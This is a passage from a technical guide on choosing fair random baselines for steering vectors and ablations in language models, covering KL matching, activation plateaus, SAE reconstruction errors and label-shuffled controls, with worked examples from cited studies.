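In practice, it is better to measure the KL than to calculate it from F. Luo and colleagues searched for each vector's strength c on a set of neutral prompts that did not overlap with the behavioural test. They accepted an average KL between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens, and never used the behaviour scores to adjust c. The search can be as simple as this:

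```
match_kl(v, neutral_prompts, target):
    low, high = 0, 1
    while mean_kl(high * v, neutral_prompts) < target:
        low, high = high, 2 * high
    repeat:
        c = (low + high) / 2
        k = mean_kl(c * v, neutral_prompts)
        if k is within 10% of target: return c
        if k < target: low = c
        else: high = c
```

The code should stop with an error if a direction never reaches the target. Silently dropping such directions would bias the baseline towards directions the model is sensitive to.

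A match on neutral prompts may not hold on others. A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests might barely affect its predictions about cooking or geography. Matching the KL on those topics would then require a very large c, and the vector would push much harder on harmful requests than the random vectors do. Random vectors, in turn, may reach the target KL only when they are long enough to move the activation far from anything the model normally computes.

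Random directions can also have a considerable effect at equal KL. In Luo and colleagues' audit of a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy, isotropic random directions had, on average, 26.5% of the vector's effect. If effects were linear, this average would be near zero, because v and −v are equally likely to be drawn and their effects would cancel. So even at a KL of about 0.1, the linear formula for the behaviour score is only a rough approximation.

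The quadratic formula for KL can fail too, because the response often stays flat at first as the push grows, then rises suddenly, as it did around the circle of weekdays. Researchers call the flat region an activation plateau. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024) found that rotating a real GPT-2 activation towards a random direction barely changed the predictions until the angle reached about 40°. Randomly generated activations had no plateau.

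*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLP blocks, which process one token position at a time. Holding the MLP outputs fixed eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The plateaus also became flatter and their edges sharper as more layers separated the push from the measurement. A sensitivity measured inside a plateau is therefore a poor guide to what happens beyond its edge, and two vectors with equal KL at one strength may have very different KL at twice that strength. Luo and colleagues accordingly say that matching the KL fixes an operating point and not a dose.

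| What the researcher matches | What is then equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Vector length | The distance the activation moves | The angle, the activation's final length and the effect on predictions |
| Rotation angle at constant length | The distance, the angle and the activation's length | The effect on predictions |
| KL divergence on neutral prompts | The average change in predictions on those prompts | The vector's length, which tokens change, and the effect on other prompts |

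KL matching is usually the best of the three methods for testing whether a concept vector has a specific effect on behaviour, because it rules out the explanation that the vector is simply more disruptive than a random one. It is unsuitable for testing whether a model responds more strongly to concept directions, because it sets the responses equal in advance. That test should match the angle or the length instead.

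Another option is to match the intended effect and compare the side effects. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small towards particular verb forms until those forms had a chosen probability, then compared the KL over all other tokens. Vectors calculated from F caused less disturbance than ones that treated all directions alike, by a median factor of 1.30. This design suits comparisons between working steering methods, but it is less useful for random baselines because most random vectors would never reach the chosen probability.

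### Ablation

Researchers usually match a random ablation by rank, meaning that they remove as many random directions as tested ones, but ablations of equal rank can remove very different amounts of the activation. Ablating one random direction in 4,096 dimensions removes 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length on average, or about 0.02%. If the tested direction carries 10% of the squared length, ablating it removes about 410 times as much.

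Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) included an early control of this kind in *Amnesic Probing*, which tested whether the language model BERT uses grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, to predict words. They trained linear classifiers to recognise a property from BERT's activations, removed the directions the classifiers relied on, and repeated this until new classifiers failed. For comparison, they removed an equal number of random directions. If the random removal harmed word prediction as much as the targeted removal did, they concluded that there was no evidence that BERT used the property.

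*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and also tried methods that remove far fewer directions. One of these, mean projection, removes one direction per class, calculated from differences between class means. BERT's original accuracy was about 94% throughout.

| Study and method | Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after targeted removal | Accuracy after random removal |
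|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues, repeated classifiers | Dependency labels | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Elazar and colleagues, repeated classifiers | Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Elazar and colleagues, repeated classifiers | Phrase starts | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, repeated classifiers | Dependency labels | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, mean projection | Dependency labels | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |

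This version of BERT has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 random directions leaves only 30. Both kinds of removal then destroy almost everything, so the gap between 7% and 12% is hard to interpret. In the rerun, the 779 random directions spanned the whole space, and removing them left nothing. The targeted removal did slightly less harm, presumably because some of its 779 directions were redundant, which made its rank lower than that of the random removal.

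Removing 41 random directions is too weak a control. It takes away only about 5% of the squared length and hardly affects accuracy, so removing almost any heavily used set of directions would look important beside it. Better evidence that grammar matters comes from another check in both studies, which gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer. After mean projection, accuracy in the dependency experiment recovered to 96.75%. Retraining alone can raise accuracy by a few points but is unlikely to account for the whole recovery.

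A fairer random ablation would remove a share of the squared length similar to what the tested ablation removes. Covariance-matched directions come closer, because each removes about 1/d_eff of the variance on average. With an effective dimension of 50, that is 2%, about 80 times the isotropic value. Another option is to measure how far the tested ablation moves each activation and move it the same distance in a random direction. This matches the size of the change but doesn't remove a particular component of the activation. Whichever control a paper uses, it should report the share of squared length each intervention removed, so readers can judge the match.

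### The GPT-2 reconstruction errors of 2024

In 2024, researchers studying GPT-2 Small compared random and tested interventions of equal length and reached a worrying conclusion, but a better baseline removed most of the concern.

SAEs reproduce activations imperfectly. Early that year, researchers replaced GPT-2's activations with their SAE reconstructions and measured the KL divergence of its predictions from the original ones. They then repeated the measurement after moving each activation the same distance in an isotropic random direction. The reconstructions changed the predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer. The errors looked "pathological", as if SAEs were systematically losing the information most important to the model's predictions.

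The random directions were a weak comparison, however, because they fell mostly in dimensions that GPT-2 hardly uses. In July, Heimersheim and Mendel tried a stronger baseline in a related experiment. They drew a random activation t from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, then pushed an original activation x towards t. Pushing x towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than pushing it towards t did, which suggested that the model was especially sensitive to directions made of real features.

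In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap with 1,000 pushes of each kind. The final layer's response rose most steeply at an average distance of 20.6 for pushes towards real activations and 26.2 for pushes towards random ones.

The baseline had a flaw. The direction from x to t is t − x, which contains the original activation with a minus sign. A push that covers a fraction f of the distance gives

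x + f(t − x) = (1 − f)x + f·t,

so it weakens the original activation as well as adding something new. A push halfway to t removes half of x. A push along an SAE's dictionary direction generally doesn't do this, so comparing the two mixes up the effect of adding a direction with the effect of erasing the prompt.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced t − x with the difference between two other activations, which were either both real or both random draws with matching covariance. They tested the directions on about 2 million tokens of web text.

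Directions that subtracted the original activation changed the predictions more than the new directions did, which confirmed the flaw. Covariance-matched differences still had larger effects than isotropic directions. But real differences had about the same effect as covariance-matched ones, so most of the special sensitivity to real activations had disappeared. Heimersheim added a note to the July report saying he had become less confident in that result.

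Subtracting x may not explain the whole gap, though, because Heimersheim and Mendel also saw a gap when they rotated activations at constant length. Such a rotation depends only on the part of the direction perpendicular to x, which is the same for t − x and t.

The new baselines also made the SAE errors seem much less unusual. At layer 6, moving an activation along a covariance-matched difference by the length of the SAE error produced nearly the same KL as the SAE error itself. The match varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. They also caution that they relied mainly on mean KL and that individual response curves were less clear-cut.

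Some of the remaining gap might come from a milder form of the subtraction problem. An SAE's reconstruction error is the reconstruction minus the original activation, so it can also erase part of the original. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, as in a least-squares fit, an SAE that misses 4% of the activation's squared length makes errors whose cosine with the original is −0.2. A difference between two unrelated activations has no systematic tendency to point against the original.

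SAE errors do change GPT-2's predictions more than isotropic errors of the same length, as originally measured. But ordinary differences between activations have nearly the same effect, so the measurement isn't good evidence of a defect specific to SAEs.

### Random pairs and activation plateaus

In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim extended the comparison by testing whether language models respond differently to feature directions than to mixtures of them. Their test doesn't require the directions to be equally strong.

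In theory, feature directions overlap slightly when a model has more features than dimensions, so each active feature produces a little noise along the others. A model that computes with such features would need to suppress this noise while still responding to active features. If so, it should take a larger push along a mixture of two features than along either one alone to get a response.

To test this, they rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B without changing their length and measured how far the activations moved at the second-to-last layer. They took the median of this response over 30 short prompts and defined the plateau-breaking angle as the smallest rotation at which the median exceeds a threshold. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but sensitivities differed by a factor of up to about 70, so some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost immediately.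 They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, equal to half the smaller of the two maximum responses.

For each pair, they measured the breaking angles α₁ and α₂ of the two directions, made perpendicular to each other, and then the breaking angle α(φ) of mixtures cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂. They fitted an exponent p to the equation

(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

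Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ measures each direction relative to its own breaking point, so a very sensitive direction doesn't get a higher p just for being sensitive.

With p = 2, the equation describes a circle in these rescaled coordinates. A mixture breaks the plateau at the same rescaled size as either pure direction, so the pure directions are not special. With p above 2, the circle bulges towards a square, and mixtures need a larger push than pure directions to break the plateau.

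For example, suppose both directions break the plateau at 30°. An equal mixture also breaks it at 30° if p is 2 and at about 32° if p is 2.42, and the angle approaches 45° as p goes to infinity.

A response with p = 2 is a quadratic form, like the approximation ½c²vᵀFv for KL. It has at most d independent sensitivities, one for each dimension, so it can't make many more than d feature directions all more sensitive than their mixtures. That is why Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim regard p > 2 as necessary for the noise suppression the theory predicts.

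The experiment compared six types of direction. The contrastive directions covered 14 concepts (such as gender and wealth), ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The MELBO directions came from a search for directions that change later activations as much as possible. The random-pair baseline averaged 30 differences between activations from randomly paired pieces of web text.

| Direction type | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
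|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| SAE dictionary | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random-pair | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |

The random-pair baseline is the most useful of the three. An average of 30 independent differences is close to normally distributed and has the same covariance as the activations, up to a constant factor. The baseline is therefore nearly covariance-matched, and it is built from real activations with the same steps as a contrastive direction. Its mean of 2.05 suggests that neither uneven variance nor averaging differences is enough to produce 2.42.

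The match isn't perfect, because the contrastive directions came from purpose-written sentences, translations and code, while the random pairs came from web text. Randomly re-pairing the contrastive prompts would control for the source of the text, but some of those pairs would still differ in the concept.

The contrastive result held in five other models from different families. It also held for different layers, thresholds and measures of response, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63. The SAE directions came only from Gemma-2-9B. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

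However, a quadratic response can also give a fitted p above 2. If pushes along the two directions partly cancel in their effect on later layers, a mixture will need a larger push even though no direction is privileged. At the midpoint, a correlation of about −0.11 between the two effects would be enough for p = 2.42. The published sweeps cover only mixtures with positive amounts of both directions. Repeating them with one direction reversed would help distinguish the two explanations, because this quadratic response would then give p below 2, while a real preference for feature directions should keep it above 2.

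Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the method on a toy network whose features are known. The network removes noise from inputs that have 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons. True feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and random directions gave about 2. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave 2.3 to 2.6, similar to the contrastive directions in language models. The exponents in language models could therefore be low because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features.

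The toy network shows that the method can detect noise suppression. It is weaker evidence about language models because its neurons apply a cubed tanh function, which suppresses small inputs by design. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact values.

They also offer other explanations for the results in language models. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness that models learn in training, unrelated to correcting noise between features. Or real activations might lie near a curved surface, and later layers might push small deviations back towards it without using any fixed set of feature directions. They argue that in either case, an exponent above 2 would still show that the model responds differently to the tested directions than to the baselines.

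However, a high exponent p is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

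## Comparing a steering vector with random vectors

Matching the strengths makes a comparison with random vectors fair, but a steering vector can still fail to beat them because the test was too small, or beat them for a reason unrelated to its concept. Studies from 2026 include examples of both.

### When random vectors do as well

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used steering to reduce cognitive biases in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They covered four families of bias, including shifts in an estimate after irrelevant information and a preference for whichever option comes first. For each family, they built a contrastive direction from prompts that encouraged the bias and prompts that discouraged it, then subtracted a multiple of it from the activations. Their bias score is the share of responses that showed the bias. With the best settings for each family, they report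 reductions in this score of 26 to 32%.

The control repeated the steering with 100 random directions of the same length, on 50 prompts per family. Steering used a strength of 1.5 for both the tested and random directions.

| Bias family | Model | Change with tested direction | Average change with random directions | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Llama | −0.121 | −0.111 | 0.628 |
| Judgment | Qwen | −0.120 | −0.123 | 0.870 |
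| Information processing | Llama | −0.116 | −0.087 | 0.187 |
| Information processing | Qwen | −0.117 | −0.100 | 0.451 |
| Social | Llama | −0.118 | −0.100 | 0.370 |
| Social | Qwen | −0.119 | −0.114 | 0.837 |
| Response | Llama | −0.130 | −0.145 | 0.508 |
| Response | Qwen | −0.120 | −0.122 | 0.942 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant. Huang and colleagues still argue that the tested directions did consistently better, by 1.6% overall. But the random directions had the larger effect in three of the eight cases, and the averages in the table differ by only 0.7 percentage points. If the tested and random directions were equally good, the tested ones would have the larger effect in at least five of eight comparisons more than a third of the time.

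The results also don't prove that the tested and random directions are equally good. For information processing in Llama, the difference of 0.029 has a p-value of 0.187, which implies a standard error of about 0.022 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.014 to 0.072. At the upper end, the tested direction's effect would be more than 80% larger than the random average.

To claim equality, a researcher has to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. The eight differences average 0.007, and if the comparisons were independent, the interval would run from about −0.008 to 0.023. That would be good evidence against an advantage of 0.05, but not against one of 0.02. Reporting how many of the 100 random directions did at least as well as the tested one would also help, because that count requires no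 assumption about how their results are distributed.

Huang and colleagues also tried directions exactly perpendicular to the tested ones and again found no significant differences. This check adds little, because random directions in these models' 8,192-dimensional activation spaces are already nearly perpendicular to the tested direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.011.

A more informative control used each family's direction to steer the other families. This reduced the bias score by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.14 when the direction and the test came from the same family. Huang and colleagues conclude that any large enough perturbation lowers the bias score, which fits the data well.

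One possible reason is that a badly disrupted model also stops giving biased answers. In preliminary runs, accuracy on ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, fell from 100% to zero at strengths of 1 or more. Other layers and settings preserved more of the model's ability, so this may not explain the whole effect. But a lower bias score means little unless the same runs show that the model can still answer questions.

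### When random interventions do harm

General disruption is a much less likely explanation for a steering vector's effect when random vectors of the same strength move the score in the opposite direction. For example, a steering vector might raise a language model's average rating of texts from 3.6 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, while random vectors lower it.

The drop in the average rating under random vectors makes sense if disruption makes the model less certain. A model that gave all five ratings equal probability would have an average rating of 3, so making its predictions more even would lower an average of 3.6. The tested vector moves the average away from 3, which is hard to explain as disruption.

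For the same reason, a vector meant to lower the score would need a stricter test. Random vectors also lower the score, so a drop would count as evidence only if it were larger than the drop they cause. Researchers who steer in both directions should therefore compare each direction with the random vectors separately.

Random interventions can also do more harm than targeted ones in ablation experiments. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied five language models that grade text, looking for the attention heads and MLP blocks that a model uses both to rate a text from 1 to 5 and to give a verdict such as yes or no. They measured the model's factual knowledge with these judging components switched off, then with random sets of as many heads and as many MLP blocks switched off instead. In four of the five models,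 switching off the random sets usually did more damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a test of factual claims rose from 81.5% to 84.0% without the judging components, but fell to 48.0% without the random ones. The paper takes such results as evidence that the judging components are fairly separate from the model's knowledge.

However, this baseline may be too destructive. The random components could come from almost any layer, so some sets may have included an early MLP block that all later processing depends on. Switching off two random MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-14B left an average accuracy of 63% on clinical knowledge, but the standard deviation over three trials was 31 points, so the damage seems to depend heavily on which blocks are drawn. Random components from the same layers as the tested ones would be a better match.

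Success with one answer format also doesn't guarantee success with another. Feldhus and colleagues copied the judging components' activations from a prompt with a five-star rating into a prompt that normally produced a negative verdict. In Qwen2.5-7B, this turned the verdict positive in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so in 96.8% of cases when the task was to judge whether two sentences were similar, but in only 0.7% when it was to judge whether one sentence followed from another.

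They attribute the failures to the last stage of processing, which turns a judgment into a particular word. They acknowledge that the copied pattern might instead be specific to ratings, but consider this less likely. Comparing a steering vector with random vectors on rating prompts alone couldn't distinguish between these explanations, because the format would never change.

### When random vectors reproduce only some effects

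Many steering studies describe changes in text instead of measuring a score. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B represents its default Assistant character, the personas it plays and the characters in its stories. They selected SAE features that were often active in prompts involving these characters and personas, then steered with each feature in both directions to produce 72 short texts in six groups of 12. Another language model compared these with unsteered texts. A feature passed if, in at least two groups, at least 10 of the 12 texts showed its effect.

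Danilov and colleagues ran the same test on 50 isotropic random directions per layer, at strengths drawn from those of the real features. The number that passed was 36 (72%) at layer 9, 30 (60%) at layer 17 and 20 (40%) at layer 22. Passing the test is therefore very weak evidence that a direction represents anything in the model.

The kinds of change were more informative. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had no clear effect across most groups, compared with 21 to 26% of the real features. Depending on the layer, 15 to 25% of the real features made the text more vivid and literary, but only one of the 86 random directions that passed did. Changes in tone were less distinctive, and at layer 9 they were slightly more common among the random directions (8%) than among the real features (5%).

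No random direction brought out the Assistant, for example by making a persona describe itself as an AI or by interrupting a story with comments on how to write it. Danilov and colleagues conclude that these effects are not a by-product of making a large change to the activations. But few real features had these effects either.

| Layer | Real features that brought out the Assistant | Random directions that did | Chance of no random ones at the real features' rate |
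|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 of 108 | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| 17 | 5 of 225 | 0 of 30 | 51% |
| 22 | 2 of 196 | 0 of 20 | 81% |

The last column treats the real features' rates as exact. At those rates, one would expect about 3.5 such random directions over all three layers, and the chance of seeing none is about 3%. This is reasonable evidence of a difference, but most of it comes from layer 9, and the results for layers 17 and 22 are almost uninformative on their own.

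The real features also had an advantage over the random directions, because Danilov and colleagues had selected them for being active in prompts about speakers. SAE features that failed this selection would make a useful second control. Testing them would show whether the Assistant effects are specific to the selected features or common among SAE features.

Danilov and colleagues used ordinary SAE features as controls in another experiment. They measured a direction pointing from the Assistant's activations to the personas'. They steered with 11 features that seemed to move the model between the two, and measured how far the activations moved along that direction in later layers. A feature that already points partly along the direction will cause some movement whatever it represents. So they also steered with 40 randomly chosen SAE features, fitted a line predicting the movement from each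 feature's cosine with the direction, and subtracted the prediction from the measured movement.

For most later layers, the remaining movement had a p-value below one in a million. But that p-value comes from comparing 40 prompts, so it shows that a feature's effect is consistent across prompts, not that it is unusual among features. At the layer where each feature's effect was largest, it was between 1.0 and 3.7 standard deviations above what the random features would predict. If the random features' deviations were roughly normal, about one in six would exceed 1.0 at any given layer, so the weakest feature would not stand out even with a tiny p-value, though those near 3.7 do.

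### Tuning both vectors equally

In the standard method, a researcher tries several strengths and keeps the one that works best. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength vary with the text. At each layer, they replaced an activation h with

h + (c·h + b)d,

where d is a fixed steering direction. They fitted the vector c and the number b to a small set of example answers, so the strength c·h + b changes from token to token.

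They tested the method on 11 tasks, such as translating text, writing C++ code and reasoning step by step, without telling the model which task to do. They compared directions learned from labelled prompts with random Gaussian directions. The table gives the average accuracy over the tasks, in percent.

| Model | Random, one strength | Random, fitted strength | Learned, one strength | Learned, fitted strength |
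|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 | 72.4 | 65.1 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.6 | 65.6 | 74.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 63.1 | 73.8 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.9 | 46.5 | 51.3 | 58.9 |

In Qwen, a random direction with a fitted strength did better than a learned direction with a single strength. This didn't happen in the three Llama models, but fitting the strength helped random directions a lot in all four models. Even pushing on a single coordinate of the residual stream gave 64.0% in Qwen.

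The fitted strength works so well because it can contain information about the task. In Qwen2.5-7B, c and b have 3,585 entries at each of 28 layers, or about 100,000 fitted numbers. The vector c can be fitted to detect when the model needs steering, and later layers can apparently use that signal even when it is added along an arbitrary direction. Good performance with a fitted strength is therefore poor evidence that d represents the task.

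In Hsu and colleagues' results for Qwen, the fully fitted learned direction outperformed a random direction at one strength by 54.5 percentage points. Fitting the random direction's strength removes 40.4 of those points, leaving 14.1 due to the choice of direction. That gap is still large enough to matter, and the learned directions did better on average in every model.

The random vectors should get the same tuning as the tested vector. If the researcher chose the tested vector's strength, layer and token positions by trying 50 combinations, they should try the same 50 for each random vector, choose among them using the same data, and then compare the vectors on new prompts. For example, the 26 to 32% reductions in *CogBias* came from a search over 93 combinations of strength and layer for each family and model, so they are not comparable with the effects of random directions at a single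 strength.

Choosing the best layer can also make a random direction look meaningful. Hsu and colleagues tested how well a direction could detect a concept by projecting activations onto it and fitting a simple classifier to the projections. In Qwen, random directions had an average accuracy of 66.4%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. At the best layer for each task, their average rose to 92.4%, compared with 98.9% for the learned directions. A direction that detects a concept with 92% accuracy at its best layer may therefore be no better than a random one.

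Equal tuning can take a long time. In Qwen, searching for a single strength took Hsu and colleagues about an hour per task, so 100 random directions would take about 100 hours. Fitting the variable strength took 168 seconds, so 100 directions would take under five hours. When a full search would take too long, a researcher can skip it for every vector, including the tested one, and set the strengths by a rule that doesn't use the outcome, such as the KL matching described earlier.

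### When a vector beats random ones for another reason

A steering vector can outperform equally strong, equally tuned random vectors and still not do what its name suggests. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) built vectors from a dataset that labels behaviour in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. The prompts listed these labels as options A, B and C. The vectors were contrastive directions for three label changes: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected.

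Gao and colleagues measured how much each steering vector raised the score of its target label relative to its source label, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length. They divided the average difference by its standard deviation across test items. Over four models and five random draws, this standardised effect was 4.94, so the steering vectors clearly had a larger effect than the random ones.

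They then kept the vectors the same but swapped two of the letters, so that A meant expected and C meant taboo. The standardised effect fell to zero.

This doesn't mean the vectors had stopped working. Suppose a vector raises the score of its original target letter by x and lowers the score of its original source letter by x, whatever the letters now mean. With the original letters, the target label gains 2x on the source label for all three vectors. After the swap, the results are as follows.

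- The taboo-to-expected vector still raises C and lowers A. But C now means taboo and A means expected, so its effect is −2x.
- The taboo-to-normal vector raises B and lowers A. B still means normal, but taboo is now C, whose score has not changed. The effect is x.
- The normal-to-expected vector raises C and lowers B. Expected is now A, whose score has not changed, and B still means normal. The effect is again x.

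The three effects average exactly zero, so vectors that only push towards letters would produce the result that Gao and colleagues found. Their measurements without the standardisation are consistent with this. After the swap, the average effect on the labels was 0.02, while the effect on the original letters was still 3.19.

However, the vectors also contained something about the labels' meaning, though the push towards particular letters often hid it when the answers were letters. Gao and colleagues rotated all three letters so that no label kept its original one. If the vectors had only pushed towards letters, the average label effect would have been about −1.5 in both possible rotations, but the measured effects were −0.33 and −0.97. When the model had to answer with the label words, the standardised effect was 5.49, and with invented codewords it was 4.71.

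The vectors included information about the answer letters because Gao and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the answer, when the model had already read the options. In a prompt whose right answer is "expected", the model may be preparing to write C, so the difference between the class averages captures both the concept and the letter. When they recorded the activations at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, the effect on the letters fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale.

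Gao and colleagues also identified a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, in which small changes have the most influence on the choice of letter. The part of each vector inside this subspace made up 15.4% of its squared length on average, but that part alone produced 96.3% of the effect on the letters, while the rest of the vector produced 1.0%.

A uniformly random vector would have less than 0.5% of its squared length in a subspace of that size. The random vectors of equal length were therefore a weak control for this effect, since they barely changed the dimensions that control the letters. Gao and colleagues also tried covariance-matched random vectors inside the subspace, scaled to the length of the tested vector's component there. These changed the model's answers almost as much overall as the tested vector did (0.091 against 0.103 on a measure of the distance between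 predictions), but their average push towards the original target letter was close to zero. The small average is expected, since opposite random pushes cancel. The similar overall change is more informative, because it shows that the model's answers are sensitive to changes in this subspace whatever the vector means.

Changing the answer format is a better test here than adding more random vectors. Researchers can also build the vector differently, as Gao and colleagues did by averaging vectors built with all six assignments of letters. This reduced the preference for letters over labels in all four models. The gain with the original letters dropped from 4.62 to 1.26, but the gain with label words rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

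The problem is common but not universal. In a test with more varied formats, Qwen2.5-7B followed the labels more than the letters. On another dataset of social judgments, four models on average followed the labels more than the letters for all five new assignments of letters.

Multiple-choice results may also not hold in ordinary conversation. Gao and colleagues tested published refusal vectors on two Llama 2 models. The vectors greatly increased the models' preference for the answer that refused, but had no clear effect on refusals in open-ended replies, where the average change was −0.13 on a ten-point scale (95% interval −0.54 to 0.18). Evidence that a vector controls refusal should therefore also include a comparison with random vectors on open-ended replies.

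### From results to conclusions

The table assumes that the tested and random vectors had the same strength and the same tuning, except where it says otherwise.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The tested and random vectors have similar effects, with a wide confidence interval for the difference | There is no good evidence that the direction matters, but it still might |
| The effects are similar, and the interval excludes any difference large enough to matter | The direction makes no important difference to this score at this strength |
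| The tested vector raises the score and random vectors lower it | General disruption is unlikely to explain the increase |
| Both change the score in the same direction, but the tested vector changes it more than nearly all random ones | The direction matters for this score, though the reason may not be the concept |
| Both produce visible changes, but only the tested vector produces a particular kind | That kind of change needs more than a large push, provided there were enough random vectors to detect it |
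| Random vectors do badly at first but much better with the tested vector's tuning | Much of the performance comes from the tuning, and only the remaining gap is evidence about the direction |
| The tested vector beats random ones until the answer format changes | The vector affects answers in the original format, but may not control the concept |
| The tested vector beats random ones in several formats, including open-ended text | The effect doesn't depend on one answer format, though other structured directions might still do as well |

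## Building baselines from shuffled labels

A steering vector can beat random vectors of equal strength because of how the researcher built it. For example, averaging differences between real activations favours high-variance dimensions whatever the examples are about. A label-shuffled baseline controls for this by repeating the construction on the same examples with randomised labels. If the shuffled-label directions do as well as the tested one, there is no good evidence that the labels mattered. However, shuffled labels often produce directions that closely resemble the original, so a failure to beat them can be hard to interpret.

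### Random concepts and random labels

The idea predates most work on steering. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method for testing whether an image classifier uses a concept, such as stripes when it recognises zebras. The method trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on striped images from those on random images, and uses the vector perpendicular to the boundary as the direction for stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

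Kim and colleagues pointed out that a randomly chosen set of images also produces a concept vector. To filter out meaningless vectors, they repeated the training, typically 500 times, against different random images and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5.

This test is too easy to pass. The t-test treats the 500 runs as independent, but they share the same concept images. Its standard error is about 22 times smaller than the spread of the individual scores, so a small accidental bias in those images can look highly significant. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, got a significant result every time they tried the test on concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as colours and aprons, or textures and great white sharks.

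Pfau and colleagues instead shuffled the concept labels among the images, retrained the vector each time, and counted how often a shuffled vector scored at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. This reduced the false positives to 5% for colours and 13% for textures, and to zero after a correction for multiple tests. A network might use colour to recognise aprons, so some of the original positives could be real, but probably not all of them were.

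Probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from activations, have a similar problem, because a flexible probe can learn almost any labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They then assigned a random part of speech to each distinct word and trained new probes on those labels. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence about ELMo's activations.

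The comparison with random labels also changed which layer looked better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap in accuracy between real and random labels was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

Random labels can be easy to predict. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table can solve this control task for every word in the training data, and that giving each word a single label removes the ambiguity of real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the activations came from a random model. The score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe. Shuffling labels doesn't remove the information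 in the activations, which is a bigger problem for steering vectors than for probes.

### Flipping the signs of pairs

Many steering vectors come from paired examples, such as two answers to the same question. Let dᵢ be the activation on the positive member of pair i minus the activation on the negative member. The steering vector is the average of these differences, rescaled to length 1. Swapping the labels within a pair changes dᵢ to −dᵢ, so a researcher can shuffle the labels by giving each difference a random sign.

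```
sign_flipped_direction(D):        # the n rows of D are pair differences
    s = n independent signs, each +1 or -1 with equal probability
    w = average of s[i] * D[i] over all rows
    return w / length(w)
```

If the examples are paired, the researcher can randomly choose which member of each pair counts as positive, leaving the prompts, the pairing and the averaging unchanged. If they are not paired, the researcher can shuffle the labels among all the examples and recompute the difference in means.

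R. A. Fisher proposed the underlying test and applied it to Charles Darwin's measurements of paired maize plants. *Multiple testing* (2026) demonstrates it with six pairs, whose differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of signs. If the differences in height are 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1, their total is 16. Only two of the 64 combinations have a total of at least 16, the observed one and the one in which every difference is positive, so the one-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

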